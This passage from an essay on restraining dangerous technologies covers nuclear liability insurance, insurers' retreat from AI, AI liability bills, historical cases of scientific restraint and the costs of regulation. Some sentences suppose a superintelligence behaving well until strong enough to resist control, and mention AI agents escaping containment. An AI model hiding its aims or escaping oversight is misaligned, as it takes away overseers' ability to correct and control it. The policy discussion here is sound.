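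It is hard to tell how much of nuclear power's safety comes from insurance. The government also licenses and inspects reactors, and the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations only after Three Mile Island, 22 years after the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers' ratings tend to agree with the regulator's reports, which suggests that insurers can recognise a badly run plant but does not show that they improve it.

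The cap is also a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because owners would contribute separately for each of the three reactors. Victims would have to ask Congress for the remaining $42 billion or more. Supporters of the cap say victims get money faster and more reliably than they would from an ordinary lawsuit. A fund can pay victims promptly and still spare the companies part of the cost, so both sides can be right.

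The Price-Anderson Act is an awkward model for anyone who hopes that insurers will stop a dangerous project. Insurers' reluctance to cover nuclear plants did hold back nuclear power in the 1950s, and Congress responded by limiting the nuclear companies' liability so that they would build.

### Insurers withdraw from AI

In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, alleging that the companies' chatbots had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide (Reti and Weil, *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, 2026). Insurers were already trying to limit their exposure. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that excluded AI claims. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

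Trout says ordinary policies probably still cover most of the harm AI has done so far, such as false information and copyright violations. They are less likely to cover catastrophes, because they almost always exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. The Washington research organisation CSIS warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers' withdrawal could harm business. It may also reduce safety, since insurers who leave the market no longer have a reason to demand precautions.

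Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants to require each of the most advanced AI developers to carry at least $2 billion of catastrophe cover. He would not let them use insurers they own individually, because such insurers would do little to restrain them. From talking to insurers, he expects a few to offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, but he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a joint insurer, as nuclear companies did, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if the developers refused.

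At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million, twice what the trillion-dollar firm expects to lose from extinction. But a premium encourages caution only if careful companies pay less. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance improves safety when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can weaken it otherwise. Insurers know little about what happens inside AI companies, though they could refuse to cover a company that lacked specific precautions.

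Reti and Weil propose raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. The bonds could extend cover to larger accidents but not to extinction, because investors would have no reason to charge for the risk of losing their savings in a disaster that would also kill them.

### Liability bills in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people harmed by AI prove their claims. However, the European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover defective software, including AI, without requiring proof of negligence.

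In the US Senate, Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that professionals make with AI, if the developers publish information about their models. That September, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

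A 2025 Rhode Island bill is closer to Weil's approach, because it would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the AI. But none of these measures would make a company pay for a catastrophe that had not happened.

Some policymakers prefer government-licensed private inspectors, who would compete to certify developers. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that a developer could choose a lenient inspector, and argues that insurers would be stricter because their own money would be at stake. That is a good argument when the losses from an accident fall within an insurer's limits, but an insurer has no more to lose from extinction than from any claim large enough to bankrupt it.

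### How far liability reaches

Liability can influence a developer most when an accident would leave victims alive to sue and the company able to pay them. A firm worth $1 trillion could pay for disasters far larger than insurers will cover. Trout expects precautions against such disasters to also reduce the risk of extinction when both have the same causes. For example, better containment of AI agents could prevent a costly cyberattack and make it harder for a more capable system to escape.

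This indirect protection fails if the first serious accident causes human extinction. A superintelligence might behave well until it was strong enough to resist control, and the first escape of a mirror bacterium might be irreversible. Shavell's other remedies for firms that cannot pay include safety regulation and criminal penalties. If these apply to the dangerous work itself, as an injunction can, they do not depend on the developer's wealth or on anyone surviving to sue.

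## What the cases share and where they differ

No court permanently stopped the work in any of the seven cases. The work stopped or slowed mainly when the developers agreed to stop or slow it, or when a funder refused to pay for it.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Tools tried | What happened to the work | How the developer responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb test | A physicist on the project | Internal calculations | Went on | Checked the danger in secret |
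| Nuclear weapons | Scientists, the public, states without the bomb | Treaties, international courts, protest, divestment | Went on, with fewer warheads than in 1986 and almost no tests | Accepted some limits they could verify, resisted the courts |
| Recombinant DNA | The biologists doing it | Voluntary moratorium, funding rules, local laws, lawsuits | Some experiments paused for months, then resumed under rules | Wrote the rules, then lobbied against stricter laws |
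| Particle colliders | A member of the public, then a few physicists | Safety reviews, lawsuits | Went on | Published reviews, fought the lawsuits |
| Engineered influenza | Other scientists and biosecurity advisers | Voluntary moratorium, export licence, funding pauses and a funding ban | Slowed | Paused for a year, then defended the work |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists outside the field | Public appeal, funders' promises, a US funding ban | Largely stopped before anyone made one | Several renounced their own goal |
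| Superintelligent AI | Researchers, including company heads | Reporting laws, proposed bans, lawsuits, protest, company rules | Went on, with short pauses | Asked for regulation and kept building |

### Five explanations

Seven cases are too few to show which of the five explanations is right, especially because several of the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a project that needs rare equipment usually has few developers and is hard to hide. The most useful cases are therefore the ones that fit an explanation badly.

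Having few developers makes an agreement to hold back easier to keep, but it does not give them a reason to make one. If each of 100 laboratories is 99% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For five laboratories it is about 95%. Of the cases, particle colliders are the worst fit for the idea that fewer developers means more restraint. Only CERN could run the LHC's experiments, and only an electrical fault delayed them. Many university laboratories could have joined DNA from different species in 1974, and as far as anyone knows they all kept to the moratorium.

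Developers' willingness to stop seems to depend more on how much they would lose by stopping than on how valuable the technology is. Governments with nuclear weapons and AI companies expect to gain a great deal, and they have been less willing to stop. Herbert Boyer gave up some recombinant DNA experiments even though the technique was so valuable that he co-founded Genentech to exploit it two years later, but he gave them up for only a matter of months. The biologists who renounced mirror bacteria also lost little, because hardly anyone stood to gain much from making them.

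A visible bottleneck is something scarce that every developer needs, such as grants, enriched uranium or advanced chips. Whoever controls it can stop the work without finding every laboratory, as American officials did when they withheld grants for influenza research. However, a bottleneck helps only if the people who control it want the work to stop. Superintelligent AI should be one of the easiest projects to restrain this way, since very few companies can make the chips, but the United States began restricting chip exports in 2022 to hold back China, not to halt development. Similarly, Congress cancelled the Texas collider in 1993 because it was worried about the cost, not about black holes.

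Governments stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where rivals could detect the tests from far away, but continued testing underground, where detection was harder. This is good evidence that detection matters. Mirror bacteria are the clearest exception, because a laboratory could work on them unobserved and there are no inspections, yet few people seem to be trying. Detection matters less when hardly anyone is tempted to cheat, though without inspections it is harder to be sure that the restraint is real.

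The developers' own wishes best match the record of which work stopped and which continued. Biologists themselves called for halts in 1974 and 2024, while the physicists at Los Alamos, Brookhaven and CERN wanted their experiments to go ahead. Influenza research fits worst, because in 2014 the US government stopped paying for projects that virologists wanted to continue. Superintelligent AI is less of an exception than it seems, because company heads who favour a slower pace mostly want everyone to slow down together, and each may still race if they doubt the others will slow down. People are more willing to stop when they have little to lose, so the biologists' example is weak evidence that an appeal to conscience would work on a company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

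### Technologies that nobody built

Some researchers have looked for examples of restraint in a much larger set of technologies. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued that people in AI had come to believe, without serious thought, that slowing it down was impossible. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Matuschak notes that she contrasts the field's huge ambitions for building AI with its timid ideas for slowing it.

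AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This definition excludes people who stopped only to protect themselves, which makes the cases more relevant to extinction risk. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. But the standard for inclusion is loose. Korzekwa (2023) says in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the project also covers actors who merely hesitated. Nuclear power is on the list even though more than 400 reactors are running worldwide.

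The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper study. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. He points out that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or started. Nobody built Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

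Maas thinks such lists undercount restraint because abandoned projects leave few records and people later assume that the technology would never have worked. That is plausible, but it is also easy to see restraint where a technology had practical problems. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, although the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave a short range. Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish, and he finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. A list of abandoned technologies also doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because it omits the tempting technologies that people built.

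Much of this restraint was also incomplete, since nine states have nuclear weapons. Partial restraint is valuable when each additional developer adds to the danger, but much less so if a single developer could kill everyone.

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas lists features that have made it easier to restrain technologies in the past: a long development path with no profitable products along the way, control by one institution, and public dislike. In 2022, he thought AI largely lacked them. Americans have since become much more hostile to AI, but several companies are still competing to build it, and they can sell each model on the way to a superintelligence.

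### Human cloning and a cancelled balloon flight

Human cloning and solar geoengineering are useful checks on the explanations, which were drawn from seven other cases. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. They made 277 such eggs to get one lamb. After they announced the result in 1997, President Clinton quickly barred federal funding for human cloning. Dozens of countries later banned the creation of cloned babies, though the United States has no federal ban. In 2005 the UN adopted a non-binding declaration calling on all states to prohibit human cloning. Chinese scientists reported cloning two monkeys by a similar method in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person.

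Human cloning suggests that restraint does not require few developers or easy detection. Many fertility clinics have some of the necessary skills, and a cloned child would look like any other. It also supports the view that restraint depends on how much people stand to gain and on what developers want, because few people want a clone and most doctors are unwilling to risk a deformed or stillborn baby. Those risks make cloning fairly easy to restrain. Gene editing shows the danger of relying on professional norms alone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, although most of his colleagues considered such editing unacceptable. He was imprisoned only after the children had been born. Punishing the first person to break a rule against making mirror bacteria might be too late.

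Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space. Cremer and Kemp point out that if a war or other disaster destroyed the system, the warming it had offset would return rapidly, probably with catastrophic effects. Harvard researchers planned a small outdoor experiment, SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust and measure how it spread. Experiments of this size would have "vanishingly small" environmental effects, according to Legal Planet's *Maxing Out NEPA* (2020).

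Federal funders had little control over Harvard's solar geoengineering project because private foundations were paying for it, as MIT Technology Review's *The US government is developing a solar geoengineering research plan* (2022) explains. No regulator stopped it. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, and environmental groups objected to a balloon test flight in Sweden, although the balloon would not have released anything. They mainly feared that research would lead to large-scale use. Harvard's advisory committee recommended a delay, and the university ended the project in 2024.

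SCoPEx shows that reputational pressure can stop a project even when outsiders do not control its funding. That pressure worked on a university that had promised to listen to the public, but it did not stop everyone. An American start-up has been releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons since 2022. E&E News' *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* describes another university team's plans to brighten clouds over the ocean, though the team denied being secretive. Tennessee and Florida have since banned the use of solar geoengineering, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026). Such bans apply even to companies that do not care about their reputation, but only within each state.

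### The 1977 directive on dangerous experiments

The United States has had a little-known general procedure for experiments of this kind since the Kennedy administration. The current version is Presidential Directive/NSC-25, which President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, signed on 14 December 1977. *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise* (Buenconsejo, Lal et al., 2019) reprints the text.

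The directive covers large experiments that might have "major and protracted effects" on the environment or on other public or private interests. It includes experiments that are likely to provoke allegations of such effects, even if the agency responsible is sure that the allegations are unfounded. This is a far lower threshold than standing in a federal court. The procedure has four steps:

1. The head of the agency tells the White House science office early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel the experiment.
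2. The agency submits a detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and possible effects.
3. The office's director consults the president's chief environmental adviser, weighs the need for the experiment against the possible harm, and can order an independent study.
4. The director makes a recommendation to the president, who must approve any experiment that may have "particularly serious or protracted adverse effects".

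For less serious effects, the agency head's approval is enough. Kennedy's earlier order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963), was stricter and required the president's approval for any experiment that might have significant or protracted adverse effects.

In practice, agencies have mainly used the directive for spacecraft that carry nuclear material, for which its ninth paragraph set out a separate procedure. Buenconsejo and colleagues found that a review panel had examined every mission with radioisotope power since 1977. The whole approval process took six and a half years on average and cost about $40 million per mission, including emergency planning. The researchers could not tell whether these steps made launches safer, and they called the president's approval a "functional formality". Opponents of the Cassini mission to Saturn sued to stop its launch in 1997 and lost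 (Ambrose, 2019, *White House Overhauls Launch Approval Process for Nuclear Spacecraft*).

Experiments on the ground that went through the procedure are hard to find. The American collider RHIC appears to have qualified for it, because a federal department funded the collider and newspapers reported fears that it would destroy the Earth. An independent study might have caught the mistakes that Adrian Kent found. Under NASA's rules, planners must also consider the directive before bringing back samples that might contain living things, such as rocks from Mars. This has not yet tested the procedure, because budget cuts ended the planned Mars mission, as Universe Today's *NASA's Mars Sample Return Is Dead, Paving The Way For China* reports.

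In 2019 President Trump replaced the directive's paragraph on launches and left the rest unchanged. Under the guideline in the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, the chance of an accident that gives any member of the public a radiation dose above 25 rem should be no more than 1 in 100,000. A dose just above that level would make few people ill straight away. RHIC's reviewers were at first comfortable with a limit ten times as high on the chance of destroying the Earth.

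The directive would do little against a superintelligence because it applies to federal agencies, not to companies spending their own money. It also provides for informing the public only after approval and leaves the final decision to a president who may want the project to succeed. A new version could require an outside review before approval and require that the result be published, but Congress would probably have to pass a law to cover private developers.

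### What a safe outcome can show

Survivors can only look back on projects that did not kill everyone, so a safe outcome is poor evidence that the decision to go ahead was sound. Suppose an observer thinks a project is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% risk of extinction. If everyone survives, the probability that it was the dangerous kind is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

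Surviving a project is barely any evidence that it was safe, because even a dangerous project would usually have ended well. Later measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses are much better evidence about the risk of the Trinity test than the fact that the air did not burn.

A longer record is harder to interpret. Suppose the observer sees 20 such projects end safely, and either all were harmless or each carried a separate 10% risk. The same formula, with 0.9^20 in place of 0.9, gives a probability of about 11% that they were dangerous. Some philosophers argue that the probability should stay at 50%, because anyone alive to look at the record would see 20 safe outcomes either way. Others disagree and compare the observer to a prisoner who survives a firing squad. He could not have noticed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. The dispute matters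 less for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors to record it.

Smaller failures avoid most of this problem because people survive to study them. The miscalculated hydrogen bomb test, laboratory infections and the escapes of AI agents show how well developers understand and control their work. People can also judge a decision, such as the one to go ahead with Trinity, by what those involved knew and how carefully they checked it. Successful restraint is just as hard to judge by its outcome, since nobody may ever learn whether mirror bacteria would have been as deadly as biologists feared.

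### What restriction costs

An unnecessary restriction deprives people of a technology's benefits without making them safer. AI Impacts estimates that between 100,000 and a million people died in the COVID-19 pandemic because vaccine trials did not use deliberate infection. It blames the incentives of ethics committees, which are more likely to be criticized for harming a volunteer than for delaying a vaccine. It also estimates that countries lose 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by avoiding nuclear power. Both estimates are rough. In a more recent case, NIH suspended tuberculosis research in 2025 under rules meant for viruses that could start a pandemic.

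By the same arithmetic as for delaying superintelligence, a restriction that causes a million deaths would save as many lives in expectation if it removed a 1 in 8,000 risk of extinction. But the patients who miss a treatment are certain to suffer, while the risk is usually disputed.

Restriction can also give too much power to the people who enforce it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a threat to justify emergency powers and then keep them. The threat of extinction would be the strongest justification. Their main example is the American response to nuclear weapons, which gave the president sole authority to start a nuclear war and greatly expanded official secrecy. They doubt that the secrecy did much to stop the weapons from spreading. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used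 more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This evidence is weaker, because a government may use such powers when its response is already failing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most extreme proposal of this kind. He suggested that worldwide surveillance and a strong global authority might be among the few ways to stop someone from using a technology that destroys civilisation. Sundaram notes that Bostrom did not claim this would be desirable overall. Cremer and Kemp fear that an authoritarian state could take over such a system.

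They do not oppose restraint, however, and they criticise other researchers for dismissing bans and moratoriums as impossible. They also want ordinary people to have more say about which risks to take. The residents' review of Harvard's DNA laboratory in 1976 is a small example of how that could work. Leaving a technology unrestricted can concentrate power too, since a company or government that controlled a superintelligence might become impossible to challenge. Restrictions are likely to threaten freedom less while developing the technology still requires rare and conspicuous equipment, because monitoring a few huge data centres intrudes on far fewer people than searching for a dangerous program that could run on any computer.
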